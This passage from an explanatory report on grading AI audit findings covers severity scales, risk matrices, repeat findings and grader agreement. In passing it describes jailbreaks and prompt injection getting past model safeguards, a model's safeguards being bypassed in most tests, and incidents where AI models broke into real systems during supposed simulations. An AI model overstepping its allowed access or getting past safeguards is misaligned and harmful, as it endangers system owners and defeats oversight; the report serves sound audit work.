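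The test figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and are for GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They only illustrate the method and are not a guide to current models. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a first calibration. Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its other bands private, so outsiders can check the reasoning in this example but not across the whole method.

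### Findings about a company's processes

When an audit finds that a procedure is missing, there is no failure rate to grade the finding by. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) offers a rule-based way to grade such findings under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It is meant for companies whose AI controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars.

The method splits the standard into 159 questions, each about one requirement. For each question, the assessor notes the evidence, how far the company meets the requirement, and how widely it has implemented the practice. The assessor also records whether a failure could have a high physical impact, whether the practice is critical to safety or security, whether the problem is systemic, and whether it has happened before.

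A program then checks 26 rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits decides the result. The possible results are met, met with an opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity and not assessed. An unmet requirement gets a harsher grade if the problem is systemic, the physical impact is high or the practice is critical to safety or security. Repetition makes the grade harsher only in certain combinations.

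The program always gives the same grade for the same inputs, but the assessor still has to judge whether a problem is "systemic", and two assessors may disagree. Anyone can trace a grade back to the rule and the evidence note behind it, and so see that judgement.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on an invented robot maker that had a well-tested emergency stop but did not monitor how its AI models performed in service. The company met 143 of the 159 requirements, with eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement. The exercise tested only nine of the 26 rules.

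The researchers also rated how well the company monitored, improved and coordinated each practice. Of the 143 requirements the company met, only 49 reached the top category, and other reasonable cut-offs gave between 32 and 66. The company is invented, but the example illustrates how a company can satisfy a requirement with a practice that nobody checks.

A process finding might be that the invented filter's developer has no procedure for reviewing its safety tests. The auditor can trace this to harm by asking which failures a review would have caught. A review might have caught the lack of long conversations in the tests, and not having one could affect every filter the company builds. A missing procedure can therefore deserve a higher grade than one weak filter, even though nobody can trace a specific bad answer to it.

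### Scales from military safety and software security

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted four levels from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and attached a response to each:

| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate immediately |
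| L2, critical | Gives materially wrong results or misses significant problems | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Gives poorer but usable results | Check samples periodically |
| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect | Handle automatically or defer |

A test of the scale used an unfinished AI system for checking companies' financial documents. In 220 runs on synthetic files, automatic monitors raised 10,453 findings. The 243 graded L2 went to human reviewers, and the 10,210 graded L3 went to automatic tracking. This cut the reviewers' workload by a factor of 43.

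Of the 243 critical findings, 220 were false alarms. The test simulator had counted hidden files as documents, and a monitor reported them as missing in every run. Losing documents would have been serious, so "critical" was a reasonable grade for what the monitor appeared to show. A separate confidence entry would have given reviewers a reason to check the monitor before investigating the same false alarm 220 times.

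A single defect, which made the system read every document as an invoice, produced 10,057 L3 findings. The system also failed to pass related documents to the component that should have compared them, and it detected none of the 100 errors the researchers had planted. The scale places missing significant problems in L2, but Boston and colleagues had assigned L3 in advance to the monitor that raised these alerts, so every alert received L3. An auditor who grouped the alerts by their common fix would have had one finding, and could have asked how much the defect damaged the system as a whole.

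*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, also fixes severities in advance. It gives each of 40 capabilities a high, medium or low severity according to the failure the capability prevents. A developer will find it hard to bargain over a severity known before the test, but the auditor needs a way to override it when the result is worse than expected.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) extended the company's severity scale for software flaws to AI products. The main factors are what an attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source overrides a model's instructions. Microsoft rates this as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without any action by that user, and as important if the user has to click something. It rates a method for reconstructing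 individual records from training data as important if the records are confidential, moderate if they are general business data and low if they are public.

Two engineers can often agree on whether a user has to click, but the scale covers only security flaws. For harmful content, including help with biological or chemical weapons, Microsoft decides whether it is in scope for investigation but doesn't grade its severity. The failing filter would probably be in scope under "malicious uses", but the developer would still have no grade for it.

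In mid-2026, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Graders score each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Graders may raise this level, for example if no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it. PIC/S drug inspectors can move a grade in either direction. A one-way rule is more sensible where developers grade their own safeguards, since they have an interest in lower grades.

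### Grids of likelihood and severity

Safety engineers often combine likelihood and severity in a grid called a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the usual design, which has likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and typically three to eight bands on each. Every cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, which uses an older version of the military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent enough for the top likelihood band. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while the 10-pound leak gets a high one.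 Yet the machine with the lower rating loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the other.

Risk grids rank findings least reliably when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Suppose an auditor scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale into low and high at 0.5. The grid rates a finding high if both scores are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Finding A has a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10, so it is medium. Finding B has a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35, so it is low. The grid therefore ranks A above B, even though expected harm, which is likelihood times severity, is 0.065 for A and 0.14 for B.

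In both findings, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. If that held for every finding, all the medium ones would have an expected harm below 0.125, and all the low ones would have at least 0.125. An auditor who followed the grid would do worse than one who chose at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that in practice, more likely harms are often less severe. This is likely true of AI too, where chatbots make small mistakes every day and nobody has seen most of the feared catastrophes.

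People who use these grids reply that the grids give a group a quick way to discuss risks and present them to managers, and that careless design causes many of the errors. The second point has some support, because a review of papers from the SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, found that most of the grids had illogical colours, with some "red" cells less risky than some "yellow" ones. Cox also conceded, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that grids can be "very useful" where likelihood and severity rise together. The fuel example is also open to challenge, because spilling 10 pounds at once may do more damage than spilling the same amount in drips.

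Better colours do not fix a grid when severe harms are rare, because they cannot restore the information that the bands discard. An auditor can still use a grid for a first sort if the original estimates stay next to the rating and someone compares close cases directly. When an auditor has no basis for estimating likelihood, it is more honest to grade severity alone and say so. Boston and colleagues did this in their test because a single synthetic system gave them no useful data on probability or exposure.

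### Hard cases

A catastrophe that seems very unlikely is hard to grade, because the grade depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure. Changing the estimate from one in ten thousand to one in a million cuts the expected harm by a factor of 100, and an auditor may have no evidence for choosing between the two. The grid in MIL-STD-882E gives the same grade, "medium", to an improbable catastrophe and an improbable mishap of marginal severity.

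Developers usually state their own estimates in words. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. An auditor would have a finding if the evidence did not support "very unlikely", but the risk itself is not a finding.

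An auditor should not give a safety finding a low grade merely because the developer considers the harm improbable. A tested barrier that blocks the path to harm is a better reason. For deliberate attacks, the auditor can also measure how much it costs to defeat the safeguards, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An auditor can also grade too severely, since almost any fault can lead to disaster in a long enough story. The auditor should therefore have to describe each step of the path to harm and give a reason to think it possible.

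A dangerous capability differs from a safeguard failure because a model can have one even when its safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the comparison shows why capability alone cannot determine the grade, because two models may be able to do similar damage while only one is easy to misuse.

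If a developer has promised safeguards for models above some level of capability, missing safeguards are a finding, which the auditor can grade by the harm the model could do. If neither the developer nor the law has set such a requirement, the auditor should report the capability to the board as an ungraded observation and note that the framework does not cover it. If the auditor left it out, a developer that promised nothing would look safer than one that promised safeguards and fell short.

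Other companies' models can also change a grade. Anthropic's draft scale measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. In its example, a jailbreak that helped find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for one flaw, but the same rule could give milder grades to failures in better-protected models after the release of GLM-5.3. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so attackers gain less by breaking into those models. The auditor should record the date and the tools used for comparison, so that readers can tell whether a grade fell because other tools improved or because the model became safer.

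Missing evidence needs its own treatment. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

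If an auditor had written "three incidents" in July, that count would have depended on how the developer searched as well as on what the models did. The record should state which transcripts the developer searched, how it compiled the list and what it left out. When evidence is missing, CEDAR-42001 marks the requirement "not assessed", excludes it from the averages and calls for the evidence. When Surve and colleagues applied the method to public records of a 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi, they could assess only 51 of the 159 questions. If they had counted the other 108 as passes or as failures, most of the result would have had no evidence behind it. If a developer withholds evidence it had agreed to provide, the refusal is itself a finding.

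### Three findings on a four-level scale

The following example scale puts harm first and uses likelihood to choose between neighbouring levels:

| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Critical | The failure opens a path to deaths or comparable harm, and someone could follow it with little further skill, access or luck. |
| High | The failure opens a path to such harm, but following it takes considerable further skill, access or luck. Also, failures likely to cause serious harm from which people can recover. |
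| Moderate | The failure could cause limited harm, or it noticeably weakens the company's ability to detect or stop a serious harm that starts elsewhere. |
| Low | The failure makes no realistic difference unless several other things also go wrong. |

A finding that reveals a path to deaths stays at High or above unless a tested barrier blocks that path. Falsified evidence is always graded Critical. If the auditor lacks the evidence to choose a grade, they mark the finding "not yet graded" and give a date for the decision. The auditor grades each finding by what it contributes on its own and notes any links to other findings.

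Three findings from the invented developer's audit show the scale in use:

| Finding | Requirement | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing filter | The framework claims that the filter stops the model from writing code to attack industrial control systems. | The filter let through 60 of 100 requests spread over long conversations. The auditor confirmed that customers use the same version. | High |
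| Unread weekend alerts | The framework promises that a person will review every high-priority alert from account monitoring within 24 hours. | Over twelve weekends, 31 such alerts arrived and nobody read them before Monday. Of these, 19 waited more than 24 hours. | Moderate |
| Outdated phone number | The emergency plan must list current contacts. | One of eight numbers belongs to a former employee. In a drill, staff reached the deputy on the next number within four minutes. | Low |

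The filter finding is graded High because the code could help someone attack a power station, and people could die. Two control-systems engineers tried the code on test equipment and had to correct it every time before it worked. An attacker would need similar expertise and access to the plant's network, so the grade is not Critical. It is not Moderate because the trick is simple, the engineers found no public tool that does the same job, and account monitoring raises an alert only after the attacker has the code.

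The auditor is highly confident that the filter fails. With a sample of 100, the true failure rate could be between about 50% and 69%, and the grade would be the same at either end. The auditor has only medium confidence in the path to harm, because the engineers tested one type of equipment. If the code ran uncorrected on another type, the auditor would have to reconsider whether the finding is Critical.

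The unread alerts are Moderate. An attacker who starts on a Friday evening could work undisturbed for more than two days, and the lapse happened every weekend, so Low would be too lenient. The grade stops short of High because a late review does not give anyone dangerous code; an attacker has to get it from the model first. Confidence is high, since the system logs when staff open each alert. The auditor also notes the link with the filter, because together the two findings could let an attacker obtain the code and keep using the account all weekend.

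The wrong phone number is graded Low, the lowest grade, because the next contact answered quickly, so the error would matter only if several other people were also unreachable. The grade would be Moderate if the plan listed no other number. Confidence is high because the auditor dialled all eight numbers. The auditor keeps the finding on the list because the company promised current contacts and can correct the number in a minute.

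## Repeat findings and how they should change a grade

The three grades above suit a first audit. If an auditor returns a year later and long conversations still get past the filter, the auditor must decide whether the repetition makes the finding more severe. AI audits are too new to have a record of repeats, but US regulators of clinical trials and nursing homes have one.

### How often violations return

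In *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (2021), Jung, Swann and colleagues, all FDA staff, followed up on 95 clinical investigators, the people who run drug trials at individual sites. The FDA had sent each of them a letter between October 2010 and September 2015 after putting their inspection in its worst class, Official Action Indicated. The researchers established what happened to 90. Of these, 63 had stopped running trials regulated by the FDA's drug centre, including eight whom the agency had disqualified. The FDA inspected the other 27 again and put none in the worst class. It found no violations by 16 and lesser ones by 11.

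Jung and colleagues sorted the violations into ten themes, such as record-keeping and informed consent. Nine of the 27 investigators (33%) repeated a theme from their original letter. For seven of them, the theme was "procedures", which mostly means departing from the trial's plan. Five of those seven repeated the same specific kind of violation, such as enrolling patients who did not qualify, while the other two departed from the plan in a different way. The repeat rate therefore depends on how broadly one defines a repeat. "Procedures" was also the most common theme in the original letters, with 73 of 206 citations, so two unrelated lapses could easily share it.

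None of the repeated violations was serious enough for the FDA to take further action. That is encouraging, but most of the investigators had stopped running trials, and those who continued may have been more careful.

Repetition can also affect which letter the FDA sends. The agency starts disqualification proceedings against investigators who break the rules repeatedly or deliberately, as it did with ten of the 95. Drug and device makers can get a warning letter after a series of repeat violations, according to BioPharm International's *New Year, Same Challenges* (2025).

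An agency can find a repeat violation only if it reinspects. In 2017, HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, reported that the FDA had not done a follow-up inspection within a year for almost half of the significant violations at food facilities, and had not done one at all for 17%. A later HHS OIG report, *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, found that the FDA was carrying out fewer inspections than before the pandemic. A low repeat rate could therefore result from missing inspections as easily as from lasting repairs.

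Nursing homes provide a more detailed record. *Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined 63 homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas over fiscal years 2000 to 2005. GAO had picked these homes for an earlier study because they had serious or sustained problems, so the results do not describe nursing homes in general.

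Of the 63 homes, 31 (49%) went in and out of compliance more than once. Nineteen did so at least four times, and eight at least seven times. Inspectors cited each of the 31 at least once for harming residents or putting them in immediate jeopardy. After correcting their deficiencies, the homes stayed in compliance for a median of 133 days, and 28% of the time they lapsed within 60 days. One Michigan home had nine periods of non-compliance. Inspectors cited it for poor prevention or treatment of pressure sores in the first, third, eighth and ninth, and it was still open in November 2006.

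Since January 2000, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, had required states to refer a home for immediate sanctions if inspectors found actual harm on successive inspections, even if the faults were different. Of the 63 homes, 27 triggered the rule, and 18 of those triggered it again. GAO had no similar homes outside the rule for comparison, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the sanctions prevented some harm.

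The rule also missed many repeats. Inspectors cited the homes for 444 deficiencies involving actual harm or worse, but the homes triggered the rule only 69 times. The gap arose partly because inspectors can find several deficiencies in one visit and partly because of two exemptions.

Under one exemption, a second finding of harm counted only if the nursing home had returned to compliance after the first. Inspectors visited a Pennsylvania home seven times in nine months and found harm every time, yet only two pairs of visits triggered the rule, because the home had often not corrected the previous problem. CMS wanted to give homes a chance to correct problems, but the exemption also let them avoid the sanction by leaving problems uncorrected.

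Under the other rule, a routine inspection that found no actual harm cleared the home's record. Inspectors found harm at a Michigan home in January 2000, none at a routine inspection in February, and harm again in November, but by then the January finding no longer counted. GAO had previously reported that routine inspections missed serious problems, so an inspection that overlooked harm could erase an earlier finding.

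### What a repeat can mean

The most worrying explanation for a repeat is that nobody removed the cause of the first finding. The Michigan home's pressure sores fit this explanation, since the home corrected its deficiencies each time and then lapsed again. An auditor can check for this by comparing the corrective action the company recorded with what its staff do now.

The requirement may also be unclear. If a developer promises to review "high-priority" alerts without defining the term, it can have the same argument with its auditor every year. Inspectors can be confused too. California officials told GAO that guidance from the regional CMS office had left them unsure what counted as actual harm, which contributed to a fall in citations for serious deficiencies. If the wording is the problem, someone should rewrite the requirement, because raising the grade would achieve little.

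Some requirements are hard to meet even for companies that try. A developer that promised a filter nobody could get past, for example, would probably fail every audit. If most developers fail the same requirement year after year, difficulty or poor wording is a more likely explanation than neglect by all of them. The auditor should not lower the grade, because the failure is just as dangerous as one caused by neglect, but the developer should stop making the promise.

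A repeat finding can also reflect what the auditor knows. An auditor who broke the filter with long conversations last year will try them first this year, while a newcomer might not think of them. The repeat is real, but another company with the same problem may avoid the label because its auditor did not know where to look. Using the same auditor again may also do harm. Medtech Insight's *BFFs With FDA?* reports on a study that linked repeated visits by the same FDA investigators to poorer devices and recalls.

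### The medical-device point system

Auditors of medical-device makers add a fixed amount to the grade for a repeat. The system comes from GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012). GHTF, the Global Harmonization Task Force, was a voluntary group of regulators and industry representatives. For each nonconformity with ISO 13485, the standard for quality management at device makers, the auditor adds up four numbers:

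- **Impact:** 3 points if the requirement directly influences the safety and performance of devices, as design controls do, or 1 point if its influence is indirect, as with training.
- **Repeat:** 1 point if either of the previous two audits that covered the same sub-clause found a nonconformity there.
- **Missing procedure:** 1 point if the company has no documented process or procedure for the requirement.
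- **Released device:** 1 point if a defective device reached the market as a result.

The total can reach 6, but the auditor records a 6 as a 5. GHTF saw no benefit in separating the two, since a 5 already represents a risk high enough to require intervention.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit serves regulators in several countries, uses a modified version of GHTF's points system. Under MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), a finding is a repeat if any audit in the previous three years identified it, although the document still gives GHTF's reasons for looking at two audits. A missing procedure now adds a point only if the company also failed to do what the requirement demands. MDSAP moved requirements on internal audits to the indirect group and requirements on the file describing each device to the direct group. The cap is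 still 5. According to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026), the programme revised its wider audit approach in February 2026, so anyone using the points should check for a newer version of the grading document.

Two of GHTF's worked examples show the arithmetic:

| Finding | Impact | Repeat | Missing procedure | Released device | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no process for training staff and no evidence of training. Earlier audits raised the same problem. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
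| A supplier changed a specification without control, and the company shipped a faulty product. An earlier audit had cited the same sub-clause. | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The 2021 rules would give the same two grades if the earlier findings were less than three years old. Without the repeat, the grades would be 2 and 4. The extra point could matter a good deal in the supplier case. Under MDSAP's *Guidelines on the Nonconformity Grading and Exchange Form* (2021), auditors should consider sending regulators an early warning if they find one nonconformity graded 5, or more than two graded 4.

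Impact affects the grade more than repetition does. If a company breaks an indirect requirement at every audit for a decade, the finding still gets only a 2 unless one of the other points applies, while a first lapse under a direct requirement gets a 3. The cap of 5 can also hide a repeat. In another GHTF example, a company had no requirement to verify design changes, released devices with unverified changes, and had broken the same sub-clause before. The points add up to 6, which the auditor records as 5. The grade would also have been 5 if this had been the company's first lapse.

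Users have complained about defining a repeat by sub-clause. Under GHTF's rules, a fault in how a company validates sterilisation and a later fault in how it validates injection moulding count as a repeat, because both concern the validation of production processes. Winter (2018), in *Workshop*, a presentation for the FDA, reported users' concerns that two nonconformities under one sub-clause may have unrelated causes and that it can be hard to tell which past audits covered which sub-clauses. Users also wondered how to apply the rule when a company moves to a new certifier, but they praised the system as a whole for its transparency, consistency and predictability.

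The points would not work as a harm scale for AI. The failing filter would get 3 points for direct impact and 1 because customers already use it. A filter that failed to block insults might get the same 4 points, and a repeat finding would raise both to the maximum. AI auditors would do better to grade harm on its own scale and copy the points system only in showing separately what a repeat adds.

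### When the developer has replaced the model

AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the second audit, customers may no longer be using the model that failed. The developer could argue that a new model cannot have a repeat finding. If auditors accepted that argument, every release would clear the developer's record, much as a routine inspection cleared a nursing home's.

Auditors need a definition that works across models, and could look for the same requirement, the same failure or the same cause. At the invented developer, the first audit found that the filter against industrial attack code failed in long conversations, because the developer's tests included none. A second audit might make any of these findings about the next model:

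| Finding about the new model | Same requirement? | Same failure? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter fails in long conversations, and the developer's tests still include none. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The filter passed new tests with long conversations, but engineers then released an old version by mistake, and it fails in them. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The filter works in long conversations but fails when requests are in Welsh. | Yes | No | No |
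| A filter against biological weapons fails in long conversations, and its tests include none. | No | Yes | Yes |

The requirement is the easiest of the three to check, which helps explain why device auditors use it. It works poorly for AI because developers write many of the requirements themselves. If a developer promised only to "prevent serious misuse", almost every safeguard failure would count as a repeat. A developer could also reword or drop a promise between audits, which would make a real repeat look like a new finding.

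An auditor can test whether the failure is the same, but the answer depends on how the first auditor described it. The biological filter's failure counts as the same if the first finding was "fails in long conversations", but not if it was "writes industrial attack code in long conversations". An auditor who looked only at the failure would also take the mistaken release as a sign that the developer had ignored the first audit, when the developer had improved its tests and then made a different error.

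Repeat findings are best defined by their cause, because repetition matters mainly as evidence that the earlier correction did not work. MDSAP gives this reason for its extra point. To decide whether two findings share a cause, an auditor can use the rule for grouping failures from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* and ask whether one specific measure would have detected or prevented both. Testing every filter on long conversations would have revealed the first and last findings in the table, so both are repeats. Those tests would not have revealed the Welsh problem or stopped engineers from releasing the wrong version.

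An auditor could still count the Welsh finding as a repeat if the first audit had called for something broader, such as having outsiders attack every filter before release, and the developer had not done it.

Sometimes nobody can say why a model fails, so if two findings involve the same requirement and the same failure, the auditor should presume they have the same cause and let the developer present evidence that they don't. For the mistaken release, the developer could show its new test results and the release records. If only the requirement or only the failure matches, the auditor should have to show a common cause.

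If a finding was caused by the company's tests, training data or procedures, replacing the model rarely removes the cause, because these usually carry over. The auditor should still grade the harm again, because the new model may write much better attack code than the old one, or may write none that works.

The record also has to carry over when a developer changes auditors. Both GHTF and MDSAP define repetition by comparing audits from the same auditing organisation, so an AI developer under such a rule could clear its record by hiring another firm. Audit contracts should require the developer to give each new auditor all earlier findings and the corrections it made. MDSAP's rules for its form keep a finding on the record even after a repeat replaces it, and AI auditors should do the same.

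### When the developer trains on the auditor's tests

A developer can hide a repeat finding without meaning to. Suppose the auditor gives the developer the 100 long conversations from the first audit as evidence, and engineers add them to the filter's training data. A year later, the auditor runs the same 100 conversations on the new model. The filter blocks 98, so the auditor records no finding and therefore no repeat. But the filter has mostly learned to recognise those conversations, and it would block only 45 of 100 new ones.

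The engineers were right to train the filter on the conversations, because a developer should make sure known failures do not return. The auditor mistakenly treated the filter's performance on those conversations as evidence of how it handles others.

To catch this, the auditor can give the developer a random half of the conversations and withhold the rest. Suppose the filter blocks 49 of the 50 disclosed conversations at the second audit but only 24 of the 50 withheld ones. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this wide, so most of the improvement is limited to what the engineers saw. If the filter instead blocked 49 disclosed and 44 withheld conversations, the auditor would need more tests, because a filter equally good at both halves would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. The split must be random, since a gap would prove little if the auditor had withheld the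 hardest conversations.

The developer may have the withheld half in its logs, because the auditor ran all 100 conversations on the developer's systems during the first audit. Unless the developer can show that it did not use them, the auditor should write new conversations that use the same trick but different wording, topics and lengths. If the auditor also changed the trick, a failure could be a new problem rather than a return of the old one.

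### Objections to automatic escalation

A rule that always raises the grade of a repeat finding can penalize companies for being audited often. Suppose two equally careful developers each have a 5% chance, at any audit, of an isolated lapse under some broad requirement. One is audited every year and the other every quarter. If an auditor now finds a lapse, the chance that at least one audit in the previous three years also found one is 14% for the first developer (1 − 0.95³) and 46% for the second (1 − 0.95¹²). The developer that accepted more audits is about three times as likely to have its lapse labeled a repeat. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, so AI auditors could well face this problem.

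GHTF's original rule avoids it by counting audits instead of years. If only the previous two audits count, the chance is about 10% for both developers. But with quarterly audits, two audits cover only six months, so a repair that failed after seven months would not count as a repeat.

Counting a finding as a repeat only when it has the same cause as an earlier one works better, because isolated lapses then don't count, however often the auditor visits. Quarterly audits will still find more real repeats than less frequent ones, but that is their purpose. For a fair comparison, the auditor should report how many audits tested the requirement as well as how many found the problem, since two failures in twelve audits suggest a better record than two in three.

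When audits are frequent, an auditor can also arrive while a company is still fixing an earlier problem. MDSAP tells auditors not to raise a repeat finding while the company is carrying out an agreed correction on schedule. Auditors who can show that the correction isn't working may instead raise a finding against the company's system for making corrections. AI auditors could adopt this exemption, provided that it ends when the company misses its deadline. CMS set no such limit, and nursing homes that left problems uncorrected escaped the rule.

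Escalation also gives people a reason to classify a repeat as a different finding. A company can argue that it belongs under another requirement, and an auditor who wants to avoid a dispute can agree. Inspectors may also give milder grades to avoid triggering the rule. CMS told GAO it was concerned that its rule might have reduced citations of serious deficiencies. The share of US nursing homes with such citations fell from about 28% in fiscal year 2000 to about 17% in 2005. Better care may explain some of the fall, but GAO had previously found that similar declines masked serious problems.

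No definition removes this incentive, but auditors can limit it. Under MDSAP, auditors are supposed to cite whichever applicable requirement leads to the highest grade. A definition based on cause also helps, because citing a different requirement does not change which measure would have prevented the finding. The auditor can list every earlier finding and its current status in the new report, which makes it harder for one to reappear unnoticed under another name. Someone other than the tester should decide disputed cases.

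Developers may also stop looking for repeats if finding one counts against them. MDSAP partly addresses this by leaving a problem out of the totals if the company can show that it had already found the problem and is dealing with it properly. The auditor still records and grades the problem. An AI auditor could likewise waive the increase for a repeat that the developer had found, recorded and begun to correct before the audit started.

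Another objection is that a raised grade no longer describes harm alone, so a reader who sees "High" cannot tell whether the failure is very dangerous or the company is slow to fix things. Repetition affects the danger somewhat, because a weakness that returned after one repair may well return after the next, but it does not make the attack code more useful. The auditor should therefore print the harm grade next to the raised one.

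With these safeguards, AI auditors should raise the grade of a repeat finding by one level unless they can give a written reason not to, such as an unclear requirement. They should raise it only once, however often the finding has recurred, and state how many times it has recurred. Any penalties can still rise with each further repeat. Repetition alone should not make a finding Critical, because it does not make a deadly attack any easier.

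This is harsher than the PIC/S guidance, which raises repeated or combined deficiencies to a higher class only if they meet its definition. That rule keeps the meaning of each class intact, but most repeats would keep their original grade. Printing both grades preserves the meaning of the harm grade and still draws attention to the failed correction.

Here is how the rule would apply to the invented developer's second audit:

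| Finding at the second audit | Cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's filter let through 55 of 100 new long conversations. | Same as before. The developer trained the filter on the old conversations but never added new ones to its tests. | High, repeat |
| Twelve of 40 high-priority weekend alerts waited more than 24 hours for a review. | Same as before. The developer set up a weekend rota and dropped it after four months. | Moderate, raised to High as a repeat |
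| One of the eight numbers in the emergency plan was wrong. | Different. Staff now check the list every month, but the number changed the day after their last check. | Low, not a repeat |

The filter stays at High because repetition alone cannot make it Critical, so the word "repeat" has to appear beside the grade wherever the board sees it. Otherwise, directors who read "High" two years running might assume the developer is still working on the first repair, when that repair has failed.

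## Checking that grades are consistent and predict harm

An auditor who raises the grade of a repeat finding by one level assumes that the levels mean the same thing to every auditor. Before anyone relies on a grading scheme, tests should show that different auditors give the same finding the same grade, and that findings with higher grades lead to more harm if nobody fixes them.

Auditors could grade findings consistently without predicting harm. If they all graded findings by how many pages the evidence filled, they would agree perfectly, but no one could learn from the grades how dangerous a finding was. Inconsistent grades can only loosely predict harm, because they depend on which auditor did the audit.

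### Measuring agreement

Suppose two auditors separately grade the same 100 findings, and neither uses Critical:

| | B: High | B: Moderate | B: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: High | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| A: Moderate | 4 | 16 | 10 | 30 |
| A: Low | 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 72 findings, but some of that is luck, because both call most findings Low. If each had handed out the same numbers of grades at random, both would have chosen High 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), Moderate 9% and Low 36%, so they would have agreed on 46%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

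kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.72 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

Plain kappa counts a split between High and Low the same as one between High and Moderate, while weighted kappa gives wider gaps more weight. If each level of difference counts as one point, the two auditors have 28 points of disagreement, compared with 66 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 28/66, or 0.58. Weighted kappa suits severity grades because people who disagree about harm usually choose grades that are close together. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters who disagreed about a prompt's score on a four-point harm scale were typically one step apart.

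Percent agreement can overstate how well graders agree when serious findings are rare. An auditor who never used High, and graded without reading the findings, would still match auditor B on whether a finding was High in 90 of 100 cases, but kappa would be zero. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI model and human experts agreed in 78% to 87% of cases on whether a counselling response was harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all cases fall into one class, because a few disagreements can lower it sharply. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports percentages for that reason. It is safest to publish the whole table. Here it shows that, of the 14 findings at least one auditor called High, both auditors called only six High.

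One audit has too few findings to estimate kappa precisely. With 100 findings, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.48 runs from about 0.32 to 0.64. With the invented developer's fourteen findings, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.92. Auditors would get a more precise estimate by grading a shared set of 100 or more written cases.

### How much inspectors vary

The same inspector can be stricter on one visit than on the next. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so lasting differences between inspectors or establishments could not explain the results. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth visit of the day yields about 12% fewer than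 the first.

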